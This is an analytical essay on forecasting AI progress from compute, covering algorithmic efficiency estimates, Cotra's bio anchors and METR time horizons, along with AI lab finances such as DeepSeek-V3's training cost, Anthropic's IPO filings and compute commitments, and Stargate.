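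Some models are trained partly on synthetic data, which is text written by other models. Generating this text with GPT-4o for Microsoft's phi-4 took compute equal to about 25% of phi-4's pre-training budget, a share Epoch AI considers unusually high. Leaving this compute out of training totals may distort comparisons between companies. Mertens and colleagues estimate that Microsoft uses compute 60 times as efficiently as small developers, and they list teacher models and high-quality data among the possible reasons for such gaps. Some of Microsoft's apparent efficiency may therefore come from other models' compute that was not counted.

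A trained model can often solve harder problems when it generates more text before answering, or when several copies work on the task. The training figure doesn't include this inference compute, which is becoming more plentiful. A November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

Tools can raise a model's performance without additional training compute. They include web search, a place to run code, and programs such as Claude Code, which gives Anthropic's models access to a programmer's files. Epoch AI finds that o3 does significantly better with tools than without them.

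These examples show that final-run compute is too narrow a measure, but not whether a broader measure of compute would predict capability better. Epoch AI calculates from press reports that OpenAI's spending on R&D compute, which also covers experiments, rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. GPT-5 may therefore have taken more compute to develop than GPT-4.5, even if its final run took less. Across the whole company, spending on compute and capability still rose together. This is weak support for a forecast, however, because it covers one company and two years, and nobody outside OpenAI can say how much of the spending went towards GPT-5.

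OpenAI's next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, fits the older pattern better. The company called the model's training run its largest ever, and a September 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* ranks Astra first on the capabilities index with 166 points, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol at 162. Astra's four-point lead over Sol would correspond to about 2.7 times as much training compute if methods had stayed the same, but they changed. Axios reports that Astra was the first OpenAI model for which other models had a significant role in supervising the training.

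Astra's two-point lead over Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 equals less than two months of progress, and Claude Fable 5.1 is ahead on software engineering, by 167 points to 164. Compute could at most have predicted that Astra would be among the strongest models, but not which skills it would lead in.

### How fast algorithms improve

In the standard forecast, the algorithmic efficiency term has to account for the progress that training compute doesn't explain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects several estimates of this term. The table combines them with the estimate from Ho and colleagues.

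| What the estimate covers | Yearly gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| Pre-training of small models | 1.5× |
| Pre-training at frontier scale | 2.5× |
| Pre-training, estimate from 2024 | 3× |
| Whole training process, estimate from 2025 | 3.5× |
| Whole training process, Ho and colleagues | 6× (range 1× to 50×) |
| Whole training process, estimate from 2026 | 10× |

The choice of efficiency estimate can change a forecast by more than a year. If training compute grows fivefold a year, effective compute takes 3.4 years to rise 1,000-fold if efficiency improves 1.5-fold a year, but 1.8 years if it improves tenfold a year.

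The wide range in the estimate by Ho and colleagues comes mainly from k, which measures how much compute contributes to capability. If k is low, algorithms must have contributed a lot, and the calculation converts that contribution into a large multiple of compute. The Llama 3.1 family gives a yearly gain of 20-fold, and the Llama 2 family gives 4-fold.

In these calculations, algorithmic progress is whatever improvement the compute figures don't explain, so errors and omissions in those figures distort it. A model trained on another model's output looks like an algorithmic advance if nobody counts the other model's compute. Likewise, if an outsider estimates a training run at a third of its true size, the model looks three times as efficient as it was. Cunningham and colleagues name uncertain compute figures for models since 2024 as the main weakness of current estimates and ask companies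 to publish the true figures.

Some algorithmic innovations save much more compute in large models than in small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) therefore argues that the steady growth of compute budgets, about 4.1-fold a year for notable models, may explain more of the measured progress in algorithmic efficiency than the discovery of new methods does. If so, slower growth in compute would also slow algorithmic progress. The standard forecast treats the two as independent, so lowering only its compute term would still leave its estimate of capability too high.

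### The record of compute-based forecasts

OpenAI's May 2018 blog post "AI and Compute" pointed out how fast the largest training runs were growing and suggested that the trend might continue. Compute for the largest run had doubled about ten times in the three years to 2018, but it doubled less than once over the next three. By 2021, staying on the trend would have required a run about 100 times as large as GPT-3's, costing between $200 million and $1.5 billion. GPT-3 had probably cost $5 million to $12 million.

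The trend had depended on developers moving quickly from small budgets to large ones, which they could not keep doing at the same rate. Language models kept improving after the trend ended, so the size of the world's largest training run was a poor guide to progress in the field that turned out to matter most. GPT-2 and GPT-3 both appeared in those three years, and GPT-3 used about 100 times as much compute as GPT-2.

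Cotra's 2020 draft report used a compute requirement based partly on the human brain and placed her central forecast for a transformative model in the 2050s. Scott Alexander reviewed the forecast in February 2026 in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, relying on John Crox's comparison of her assumptions with Epoch AI's later measurements. Cotra had expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew about 10.7-fold.

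She was close on spending and on FLOP per dollar. About three quarters of the error, measured on a logarithmic scale, came from algorithmic efficiency, which she expected to improve by 30% a year. Epoch AI's figures implied 200%, or a tripling each year. With all three factors combined, her forecast had effective compute growing 3.6-fold a year, so a target 12 orders of magnitude away would take almost 22 years to reach. At the 10.7-fold growth implied by Epoch AI's figures, it would take less than 12.

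Cotra's main evidence on algorithms was the image-recognition study that found the required compute halved every 16 months. She assumed a slower rate because she doubted that a narrow, well-defined task was representative. Alexander argues that the task was too easy and that efficiency improves faster at the frontier. Cotra had warned that she spent less time on this term than on any other main component. Her model nevertheless gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the median forecast of 2026.

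The figure of 10.7 is uncertain because it includes a disputed estimate of algorithmic progress. With the lowest and highest estimates in the table above, effective compute would have grown between 5.4-fold and 36-fold a year. Even the lowest rate exceeds Cotra's forecast, so she clearly underestimated growth, but it is unclear by how much.

Alexander thinks the model's structure is sound because correcting one or two inputs brings its answer close to current expectations. In 2023 Tom Davidson, a researcher on AI forecasting, published a version that allowed for AI speeding up AI research, with a median date of 2043. Crox reran it with the newer figures and got 2030. But agreement with current opinion is a weak test, because many forecasters use the same data and similar models. Cotra's estimate of the compute required remains untested because nobody has yet built a system that everyone accepts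 as transformative.

The commenter David Schneider-Joseph pointed out another problem with that estimate, reported in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*. Cotra estimated that 2020 algorithms were roughly 300 times less efficient than the brain, give or take a factor of ten, partly by comparing dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Most of these comparisons would have given almost the same answer 20 years earlier or later, even though the algorithms would have been very different. If algorithms become three times more efficient each year, 20 years of progress reduces the compute required by a factor of more than three billion.

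*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, from November 2025, uses a proportional link between R&D compute and the METR time horizon instead of the comparison with biology. Under this rule, if the yearly growth of compute halves on a logarithmic scale, for example from 100-fold to tenfold, the horizon's doubling time rises from seven months to 14. The researchers applied the rule to OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028. On those projections, AI would complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 under the earlier trend. At 80% reliability the delay is seven years, because that horizon is shorter and more of its growth has to happen after compute growth has slowed.

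They tested one part of the model on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. A single slope relating log compute to log time horizon explained 91% of the variation within the families, over about four orders of magnitude of compute. The horizon levelled off somewhat for the largest models, perhaps because Meta trained its large and small models on the same amount of text. Most of the horizons were estimated from other benchmarks. The test supports the claim that more training compute lengthens the horizon when methods stay fixed, but provides little evidence about how fast methods improve.

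The model assumes that experimental compute alone determines algorithmic progress. AI that does useful research would weaken that link, and METR's investigation of Anthropic suggests that this is already happening. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that progress could accelerate without any growth in compute or human labour only if each additional point on the capabilities index raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. They roughly estimate the actual gain at 9% and rising. On those figures, compute still limits progress, but a fixed ratio between compute and the time horizon is already doubtful.

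### Compute forecasts and simple extrapolation

A forecaster can also ignore inputs and extend the trend in past test scores. Ho and colleagues tried this with data up to September 2024. They chose that cutoff, just before the first reasoning models appeared, as an especially hard case, but the forecast only slightly underestimated the following year's progress.

Published figures allow a rough check of a compute forecast. In 2024 a forecaster might have assumed that training compute would grow fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold. With k at 0.168, those assumptions predict an improvement of 0.45 units a year, fairly close to the frontier's actual rate of about 0.55. But the compute of most leading models grew much more slowly than that of the largest runs, by no more than about 1.6-fold a year after GPT-4. Using this more accurate figure lowers the prediction to 0.26 units,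 less than half the actual rate. The fivefold assumption gives a closer prediction because its error partly offsets an underestimate of algorithmic progress.

If anything, this comparison favours the compute method, because it uses a value of k that nobody had published in 2024. Even so, it gives no reason to think compute forecasts have beaten simple extrapolation over a year or two. Forecasters had less choice of method over longer periods, because in 2020 they had no broad capability index or time-horizon series to extend, whereas records of training compute went back many years.

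Extrapolating from scores can show a change in the pace of progress only after it has happened. Ho and colleagues find in retrospect that the pace nearly doubled around April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. In simulations, their method usually detected a doubling within two or three months, but it also reported an acceleration in 38% of cases where none had happened. Compute data can give earlier warning of a slowdown, because spending plans and construction schedules are visible years ahead, but they would not have revealed the arrival of reasoning models.

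Both dates forecast in November 2025 for month-long tasks may be too late. METR estimated a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for a model released in February 2026, and a working month is about 167 hours. If the horizon doubles every four months, as more recent accounts suggest, it will reach a month around May 2027, two years before the extrapolated date and about six before the date from the compute model. The 12-hour estimate has a wide margin of error, but even from its lower limit of 5 hours, the horizon would reach a month by late 2027 at the same rate.

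## What a model costs and what a laboratory spends

A forecast that starts from money has to establish what the money bought. Reports on the cost of AI often confuse four sums:

- The rental value of the final training run is the number of chip-hours in that run multiplied by a market price for renting the chips. A developer that owns its chips never pays this sum.
- R&D compute spending covers computing for all research and training, not only the final run.
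- The total compute bill adds the cost of running models for customers.
- Total operating expense adds salaries, marketing, fees to partners and the other costs of running the business.

A company's total spending can be about ten times the cost of its models' final training runs. MiniMax, a Chinese developer of language and video models, had to publish its accounts when it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. From these accounts, Epoch AI finds that MiniMax spent $314 million in the first nine months of 2025, including $180 million on compute, of which $142 million was for R&D. The final training runs of the models it released that year cost roughly $32 million, according to an estimate explained below.

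Net loss, which often makes headlines, is a poor substitute for any of these. Anthropic lost $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026, but Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs* (2026) attributes $72.4 billion of this to a change in the value of convertible notes, which are loans that investors can swap for shares, and similar instruments. The notes became more valuable because Anthropic did, so this part of the loss was not spending on compute.

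### Converting FLOP into dollars

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an Epoch AI analysis, estimate the rental value of a training run with the formula

cost in dollars = training compute ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

This is the hardware method in reverse. Dividing the training compute by each chip's achieved speed gives the chip time in seconds, and dividing by 3,600 converts that to hours.

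For the Chinese models in their study, Denain and Wu assume that the developers used Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market. The H800 has the same peak speed but moves data between chips more slowly, so they expect lower utilisation than in an American data centre. They assume utilisation of 15–35% for most training and a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour.

DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, is a good test because DeepSeek also published its chip-hours. The model uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so 6 × N × D gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek trained it mostly with 8-bit numbers, for which Denain and Wu put the H800's peak at 1.513 × 10^15 FLOP/s. At 25% utilisation and $2 an hour, the formula gives 2.4 million chip-hours and a cost of $4.8 million. Across the combinations of Denain and Wu's assumptions, the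 cost ranges from $2.6 million to $12 million.

DeepSeek's own figure for pre-training was 2.66 million chip-hours, or $5.3 million at $2 an hour, which is close to the middle estimate. Someone who knew the exact number of parameters and tokens but not the chip-hours would still have had estimates that varied more than fourfold. The H800's peak speed is also uncertain: NVIDIA's 8-bit figure for the H100 is almost a third higher than the one used here, and using it for the H800 would lower every estimate by about a quarter.

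### DeepSeek-V3 and the $5.6 million figure

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* lists 2.664 million H800 hours for pre-training, 119,000 for teaching the model to handle longer texts and 5,000 for post-training. DeepSeek multiplied the total of 2.788 million hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour to get $5.576 million. It didn't claim to have paid this amount, and it stated that the sum excludes earlier research and experiments on the model's design, algorithms and data. The sum also excludes salaries, the cost of serving users and the training of another DeepSeek model, a reasoning model whose output was part of V3's training data.

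Few people noticed the $5.6 million figure until DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, on 20 January 2025. The company's free chatbot app soon topped Apple's American download chart, and on 27 January Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of its market value. Many commentators took the figure to be the cost of R1, or even DeepSeek's total spending, and compared it with the billions that American companies were spending.

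OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, almost 900 times DeepSeek's figure for V3, but OpenAI's total covers a year of research and DeepSeek's covers a single training run. It is fairer to compare V3 with another single model, Llama 3.1 405B. At $2 an hour, Llama's 30.84 million H100 hours would have cost $62 million, 11 times the figure for V3, and the ratio in FLOP is nearly the same. By DeepSeek's account, V3 beat Llama on most benchmarks, so DeepSeek did make a large efficiency gain, but it was roughly tenfold, not several hundredfold. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, a tenfold gain equals about two years of progress and a 900-fold gain about six.

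Some critics made the opposite mistake and treated estimates of DeepSeek's hardware as the true cost of the model. At the end of January 2025, the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, including the H800 and the slower H20. It put the cost of DeepSeek's servers at about $1.6 billion, nearly 300 times the published figure. Both figures could be right, because servers last for several years and SemiAnalysis believed that DeepSeek shared its chips with High-Flyer, the hedge fund it grew out of, and used them for research and serving customers as well as training. Running all year, 50,000 chips would provide 438 million chip-hours, of which the final run of V3 would take 0.6%.

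The hardware estimate is much less certain than the cost of the run. Anyone can check DeepSeek's chip-hours against the size of the model and its training data, but SemiAnalysis based its estimate on industry sources that outsiders can't examine. Chips that DeepSeek may have obtained in violation of US export controls would be especially hard to count.

In a paper on R1 published in *Nature* in September 2025, DeepSeek put the cost of turning V3 into R1 at $294,000, again at $2 per H800 hour. Adding this to the figure for V3 gives about $5.9 million, so the people who had attributed $5.6 million to R1 were close to the rental value of its final training, though wrong about what that value included. In the supplementary material, DeepSeek also disclosed that it had used A100 chips, an older Nvidia model, to prepare experiments on a smaller model. Neither the V3 paper nor the R1 paper gives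 the total for R&D compute.

### The final run as a share of R&D compute

Two other Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai (which makes the GLM models), disclosed their total R&D compute spending in the documents for their stock-market listings. Denain and Wu used the formula above to estimate the rental value of each company's final training runs, then calculated its ratio to that total. They compared the results with an earlier Epoch AI estimate for OpenAI.

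| Company | R&D compute spending | Final runs as a share |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax, year to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, year to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

Companies pay for most of a model's research before they release it, so Denain and Wu matched each year of spending with models released up to a quarter later. For MiniMax, they compared spending from October 2024 to September 2025 with the models it released in 2025. They included both pre-training and post-training, and counted a base model only once when the company had also released a fine-tuned version.

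They then drew 50,000 random combinations of utilisation, price and, where a company had disclosed too little, training compute. Each draw applied the same price and the same basic level of utilisation to all of a company's models. That is reasonable if price and utilisation depend on the market and hardware of the time, but averaging over many models then doesn't cancel the errors. For example, if the true price was $3.00 rather than $2.00, every model's estimated cost is too low by a third, and so is the share.

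MiniMax's result depends heavily on one model, the video generator Hailuo 02. Denain and Wu estimate that it cost $18 million, with a 90% confidence interval of $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo family, final training runs make up about 12% of MiniMax's spending, with an interval of 6.4% to 23.5%. This understates the true share, because the calculation removes Hailuo's final training from the numerator but leaves any research on Hailuo in the denominator. If the other models cost the $17 million that the 12% implies, the overall share ranges from about 16% to 48% across Hailuo 02's interval, so final runs account for less than half of the spending even at the high end.

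The denominators are also uncertain. Epoch AI's separate breakdown of company spending gives almost the same figure for MiniMax, $142 million, but for the first nine months of 2025 rather than the full year to September. If the shorter period is correct, the twelve-month total must be larger and MiniMax's share lower than 22.6%. Z.ai's figure covers fees to outside compute providers but not the cost of hardware the company owns, so its share is probably too high. Denain and Wu also give two ranges for utilisation in reinforcement learning, 5–20% in the main text and 1–10% in the appendix. Using the lower range would raise the estimated cost of that stage of training, and therefore the share.

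Final runs account for a larger share of FLOP than of spending, because experiments leave chips idle more often while researchers wait between runs, fix errors and restart failed jobs. If final runs took 10% of the money and achieved twice the utilisation of everything else, they would account for about 18% of the FLOP.

Companies behind the frontier might spend a larger share on final runs, since they can copy what the leaders have found to work. MiniMax fits this pattern, and Anthropic has accused it of distilling Claude through more than 13 million exchanges. Z.ai's share, however, is close to OpenAI's. Denain and Wu think data from three companies, with wide margins of error, is too little to settle the question.

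A forecaster could estimate from these shares that R&D compute spending is between 4 and 10 times the rental value of the final runs. For DeepSeek-V3, that would be $25 million to $58 million. This estimate is rough, because DeepSeek may have experimented much more or less than the three companies in the comparison, and some of its research served several models.

The multiplier is riskier when a forecaster uses it to estimate growth. If final runs always took the same share of R&D compute, their cost would grow as fast as the total, and a forecaster could use either. But OpenAI's share probably changed between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. A forecaster who tracked only these two models would probably have seen training compute fall in a year when research spending almost doubled.

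### Anthropic's accounts

The most detailed spending figures from a leading American laboratory come from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October for its planned stock-market listing. On the cover, Anthropic warns that the information is incomplete and may change, and that no regulator has ruled on its accuracy.

Anthropic reported $8.95 billion for compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) subtracts the $2.38 billion that Anthropic reported as the cost of serving paying customers and the article's own upper estimate of $640 million for free access to Claude. That leaves at least $5.93 billion for training, research and Anthropic's internal use of Claude.

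The table compares these sums with the first half of 2025. Total operating expense is the sum of Anthropic's revenue and its operating loss.

| Anthropic's spending | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion | 2.3× |
| Training, research and internal use (at least) | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion | 4.9× |
| All compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion | 3.8× |
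| Total operating expense | $3.3 billion | $17.0 billion | 5.2× |

Anthropic's spending grew between 2.3-fold and 5.2-fold in a year, depending on which spending figure a forecaster uses. Most reports quote the total compute bill, which grew more slowly than the part that includes research because serving customers took a falling share. In the worked example of the standard forecast, raising spending growth from 3.8-fold to 4.9-fold a year brings the 1,000-fold level forward by almost four months. Total operating expense grew at about the same rate as the research part, but for unrelated reasons. Hindustan Times reports that sales, marketing and partnership costs rose from $120 million to $3.2 billion, mainly because Anthropic paid more in fees to the cloud companies and other partners that resell Claude.

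Anthropic does not divide the $5.93 billion between training, research and internal use, or give the cost of any single model. It describes its compute as one shared resource and does not disclose how much capacity goes to each kind of work, how much comes from each type of chip, or how many gigawatts it uses. Without the mix of chips, an outsider can't convert this spending into FLOP with any precision.

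If final runs took between 9.6% and 22.6% of the $5.93 billion, as at the three companies above, Anthropic spent between $0.6 billion and $1.3 billion on them in six months. These values may be too high, because the $5.93 billion includes internal use of Claude, some of it for ordinary office work and some for research. As Claude does more of Anthropic's research, R&D compute becomes harder to separate from inference compute, even for the company.

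The split of compute between customers and research can also change quickly. Anthropic says customer demand has consistently exceeded its available compute, so every chip it assigns to research could have earned revenue. A future rise in total compute spending might therefore go mostly to serving customers, unlike the rise between 2025 and 2026.

### Higher prices in the third quarter

Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 2 November, added results for July to September. Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the quarter, more than in the whole first half, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026). CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026) puts this spending at $18.8 billion for the nine months to September, out of total operating expenses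 of $34.5 billion. The interim accounts are unaudited, as Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*.

Half of the quarter's compute bill, $5.0 billion, paid for capacity that Anthropic rented at short notice. The company says this capacity costs significantly more than comparable capacity under its multi-year contracts, but not how much more. The bill therefore rose faster than the amount of compute.

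Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic earned $2.08 of revenue per dollar of compute in the second quarter, which implies a compute bill of about $5.6 billion. The third-quarter bill of $9.9 billion is 78% higher. If short-term capacity cost a hypothetical 50% more than capacity under long contracts, the $5.0 billion spent on it bought only what $3.3 billion would have bought under those contracts. The third-quarter bill would then be $8.2 billion at long-contract prices, and compute would have grown by 48%. This assumes that Anthropic rented no short-term capacity in the second quarter. If it rented some, the adjusted growth would be higher.

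Anthropic expects to use more short-term capacity in the near future, so its spending may continue to grow faster than its compute. This should reverse once suppliers deliver the cheaper capacity under its long contracts, which it will record as an expense only as it arrives.

Total operating expense is even harder to interpret. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that Anthropic's rose from $10.6 billion to $17.5 billion in one quarter. The third-quarter total includes $2 billion of non-cash charges, unrelated to compute, for a programme that matches employees' donations to charity.

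### How close the press-based estimates came

Before the prospectus, outsiders relied on journalists with access to company documents or to people who had seen them. Epoch AI estimated Anthropic's 2025 spending from an article in The Information, a technology news site, on the company's projections as of December 2025. The article put the cost of training models at $4.1 billion, which Epoch AI took to mean R&D compute. It also gave a gross margin (the share of revenue left after the cost of providing the service) of 40% on revenue of $4.5 billion. Epoch AI assumed that the other 60%, or $2.7 billion, went on compute for customers. These two compute figures add up to $6.8 billion.

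Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026) reported the actual amounts in late September, using a draft of the prospectus. Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* gives the same compute figure, rounded to $7.3 billion, using the public version a month later.

| Anthropic in 2025 | Epoch AI's estimate | Prospectus | Estimate too low by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.5 billion | nearly $4.6 billion | 2% |
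| Compute | $6.8 billion | $7.33 billion | 7% |
| Total operating expense | $9.7 billion | $12.65 billion | 23% |

The missing $530 million causes an error in compute that is small for this purpose, equal to about three weeks of growth at the fourfold yearly rate given in Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Assumptions about utilisation or the price of a chip-hour usually cause much larger errors.

The estimate of costs other than compute was far less accurate. Epoch AI's figures left $2.9 billion for these costs, including salaries, while the prospectus implies $5.3 billion. Epoch AI had calculated total expenses from revenue and a projected EBITDA loss, which is the loss before interest, taxes and the falling value of equipment and other assets. Companies often leave pay in shares out of such projections too, which may explain much of the gap. Epoch AI had called its estimates for Anthropic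 somewhat speculative because it is rarely clear from second-hand reports which accounting rules the company used.

One success doesn't show how accurate press-based estimates usually are. The projections dated from the last month of the year, when Anthropic already knew most of its costs, and a projection made in January would have been a harder test. Errors could also cancel out in the total, for example if R&D compute was higher than $4.1 billion and compute for customers was lower than $2.7 billion. The half-year figures offer a partial check. Anthropic spent $1.02 billion on serving customers in the first half of 2025, so Epoch AI's estimate leaves about $1.7 billion for the second half. That is plausible, since revenue roughly tripled between the two halves and serving costs fell as a share of revenue.

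OpenAI's figures are less certain because it has not published a prospectus. It filed confidentially and has postponed its listing to 2027. Its audited accounts for 2025 became public through the writer Ed Zitron, and *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, reports that the Financial Times verified them. OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, and paid close to half of that $34 billion to Microsoft, its largest supplier of compute.

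Those payments, at most $17 billion, are consistent with the testimony of OpenAI's president. The $50 billion planned for 2026, which Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) also reports, was to be triple the 2025 amount, which implies nearly $17 billion for 2025. The agreement is encouraging but may be partly accidental, because payments to Microsoft may include items other than compute and OpenAI also rents compute from other suppliers.

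If OpenAI's total compute spending was about $17 billion, the $9 billion that Epoch AI derived from press reports for R&D compute would be a little over half of it. The $9 billion was a projection made before the year ended. The R&D share of compute spending also varies between companies, and was 79% at MiniMax and 95% at Z.ai, according to their published accounts. OpenAI serves far more users than either, so its share is expected to be lower, but nobody outside the company can yet say by how much.

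## Capital spending, purchase commitments and announced investment

The compute bills in the previous section paid for existing capacity. Forecasters also use money that companies have promised to spend later, though companies can back out of some promises much more easily than others. The table ranks five kinds of figure from firmest to weakest. Its Anthropic examples come from the company's prospectus, and Tom's Hardware lists the contracts in it individually.

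| Kind of figure | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Money spent | The company has paid for equipment or used the capacity | Anthropic's $18.8 billion compute bill for January to September 2026 |
| Leases begun | The supplier has delivered and rent is running | The first Google chips that Anthropic leases under its $161.2 billion agreements with Broadcom |
| Non-cancellable commitments | The company must pay later, even if it no longer wants the capacity | Anthropic's minimum of $110 billion to Amazon by April 2036 |
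| Cancellable commitments | A contract exists, but the company can end it | Anthropic's contract with SpaceX for up to $120.5 billion |
| Announcements | The company states a plan, with or without contracts | The $500 billion Stargate project |

Under the Amazon contract, Anthropic must pay for at least $110 billion of services even if it uses less, according to Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b*. The SpaceX amount is a maximum because either side can cancel on 90 days' notice once the initial periods end in January and March 2027. Anthropic could therefore leave by about the end of June 2027. At the full rate of $3.1 billion a month from December 2026, it would have paid about $22 billion by then, plus whatever it paid before December.

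A firm obligation to pay for capacity doesn't guarantee that it will arrive on time. The cloud company Nscale, for example, bills Anthropic only for capacity that has been delivered and accepted. Another supplier, Lambda, must secure a building for most of its $41.3 billion contract, and either side can end that part of the contract if Lambda doesn't secure one in time.

### From a contract to a trained model

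Anthropic says it buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. If a training run then takes two to five months, a model trained on capacity bought today would be finished in 14 to 23 months, not counting safety tests and release.

Larger projects take longer. Epoch AI estimated the lead time, from planning to use, for investments of different sizes:

| What the developer needs | Investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
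| Rented chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Purchased chips | $30 million to $1 billion | Half a year |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade of a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Lead times grow by roughly a year with each tenfold increase in investment. Epoch AI argued that this would slow the growth of compute, because investors want to see the returns on one project before they pay for a much larger one. It expected the first trillion-dollar cluster around 2035, rather than in 2030 as the existing trend implied. The slowdown had not appeared by 2026, when OpenAI planned to triple its compute spending. Epoch AI acknowledged that the extra delay might be only four months per tenfold increase, and that companies can sometimes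 build much faster. xAI, for example, completed its first Colossus data centre in Memphis in 122 days.

Getting electricity to a data center can take longer than constructing the building. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* reports that the wait for a grid connection in Northern Virginia grew from two years to as much as seven. The most efficient gas turbines also take up to seven years to arrive, so the developer of OpenAI's Texas site bought turbines derived from jet engines.

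Even chips already sold may not be in service yet. By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). About 16 million of these were operating by then if chips take three months to enter service, and about 12 million if they take six.

### Several totals for Anthropic's commitments

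In autumn 2026, journalists published totals for Anthropic's future compute spending ranging from about $450 billion to about $900 billion. The totals differ mostly because they include different contracts.

Reuters saw a confidential draft of Anthropic's prospectus in September and reported contracts with six partners totaling at least $518 billion (*Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*, published by CNA, 2026). The amounts for Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Broadcom, AMD and xAI (now part of SpaceX) add up to that total. Reuters also reported that about 80% was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use. The contracts with Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Broadcom make up that share.

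Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October with the total left blank. MarketWatch calculated up to $807 billion that day, as IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) reports, and Tom's Hardware reached the same upper value by adding the contracts. The following steps lead from one total to the other:

| Contracts included | Added | Running total |
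|---|---|---|
| Six partners in the September report | | $518 billion |
| Higher amounts for SpaceX, Microsoft and Google | $53 billion | $571 billion |
| Nscale and Lambda | $86 billion | $657 billion |
| Google chips for delivery in 2028–2031 | $125–150 billion | $782–807 billion |

The third total is consistent with the "over $600 billion" of existing commitments reported in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Boasts $16B In H1 Sales Despite $80.7B Net Loss* (2026). That article describes another $150 billion as still under negotiation, whereas Fortune treats a similar amount as reserved capacity. Fortune added this capacity to $417 billion of agreements to get $542–567 billion, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity* (2026). The lowest total, about $450 billion, is the Wall Street Journal's figure for cloud agreements, quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Files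 Its S-1*. It probably leaves out the Broadcom agreements, which are equipment leases.

Anthropic supplied the missing total a week later, in its amended filing of 2 November. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reports it as $895.4 billion, with $70 billion due within twelve months. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) gives $900.9 billion from the amendment of 10 November. The total is larger than the sum of the named contracts, probably because Anthropic has other deals that it did not describe in October. Some payments also run until 2045, nine years after the last named contract ends.

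The two official totals for Anthropic's commitments, which the company presumably calculated in the same way, differ by only 0.6%. A forecaster who instead compared the September and November totals would conclude that the commitments had grown by 74% in six weeks.

The $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027 is the most useful number for a forecast, although it is only 8% of the total. Anthropic's compute bill for the previous twelve months was between $21 billion and $24 billion, depending on how much of its 2025 spending fell in the last quarter. Existing contracts alone would therefore roughly triple its spending, close to the recent fourfold rate. Anthropic could spend less if the $70.7 billion includes SpaceX payments that it can cancel, or more because it rents extra capacity at short notice.

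Dividing a total evenly over the length of the contracts overstates the early payments, because payments start low and rise as suppliers deliver the capacity. Tom's Hardware did this for most of the largest deals and got an average of $103 billion a year, well above what Anthropic owes in the coming year.

### Stargate from promise to delivery

In January 2025 President Trump announced Stargate, a $500 billion plan by OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank to build AI data centres. Work on the first site, in Abilene, Texas, had already begun. The site's developer, Crusoe, had applied for a permit to build a power plant there five months before the announcement, according to Cleanview.

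In September 2025, OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank named five more Stargate sites and said they planned 7 gigawatts of capacity and more than $400 billion of investment over three years. Constellation Research's *Stargate ramps as OpenAI, Oracle, Softbank outline 5 new data centers* (2025) attributes 5.5 of those gigawatts to Abilene, but that must be wrong because the site's planned capacity was about 1.2 gigawatts.

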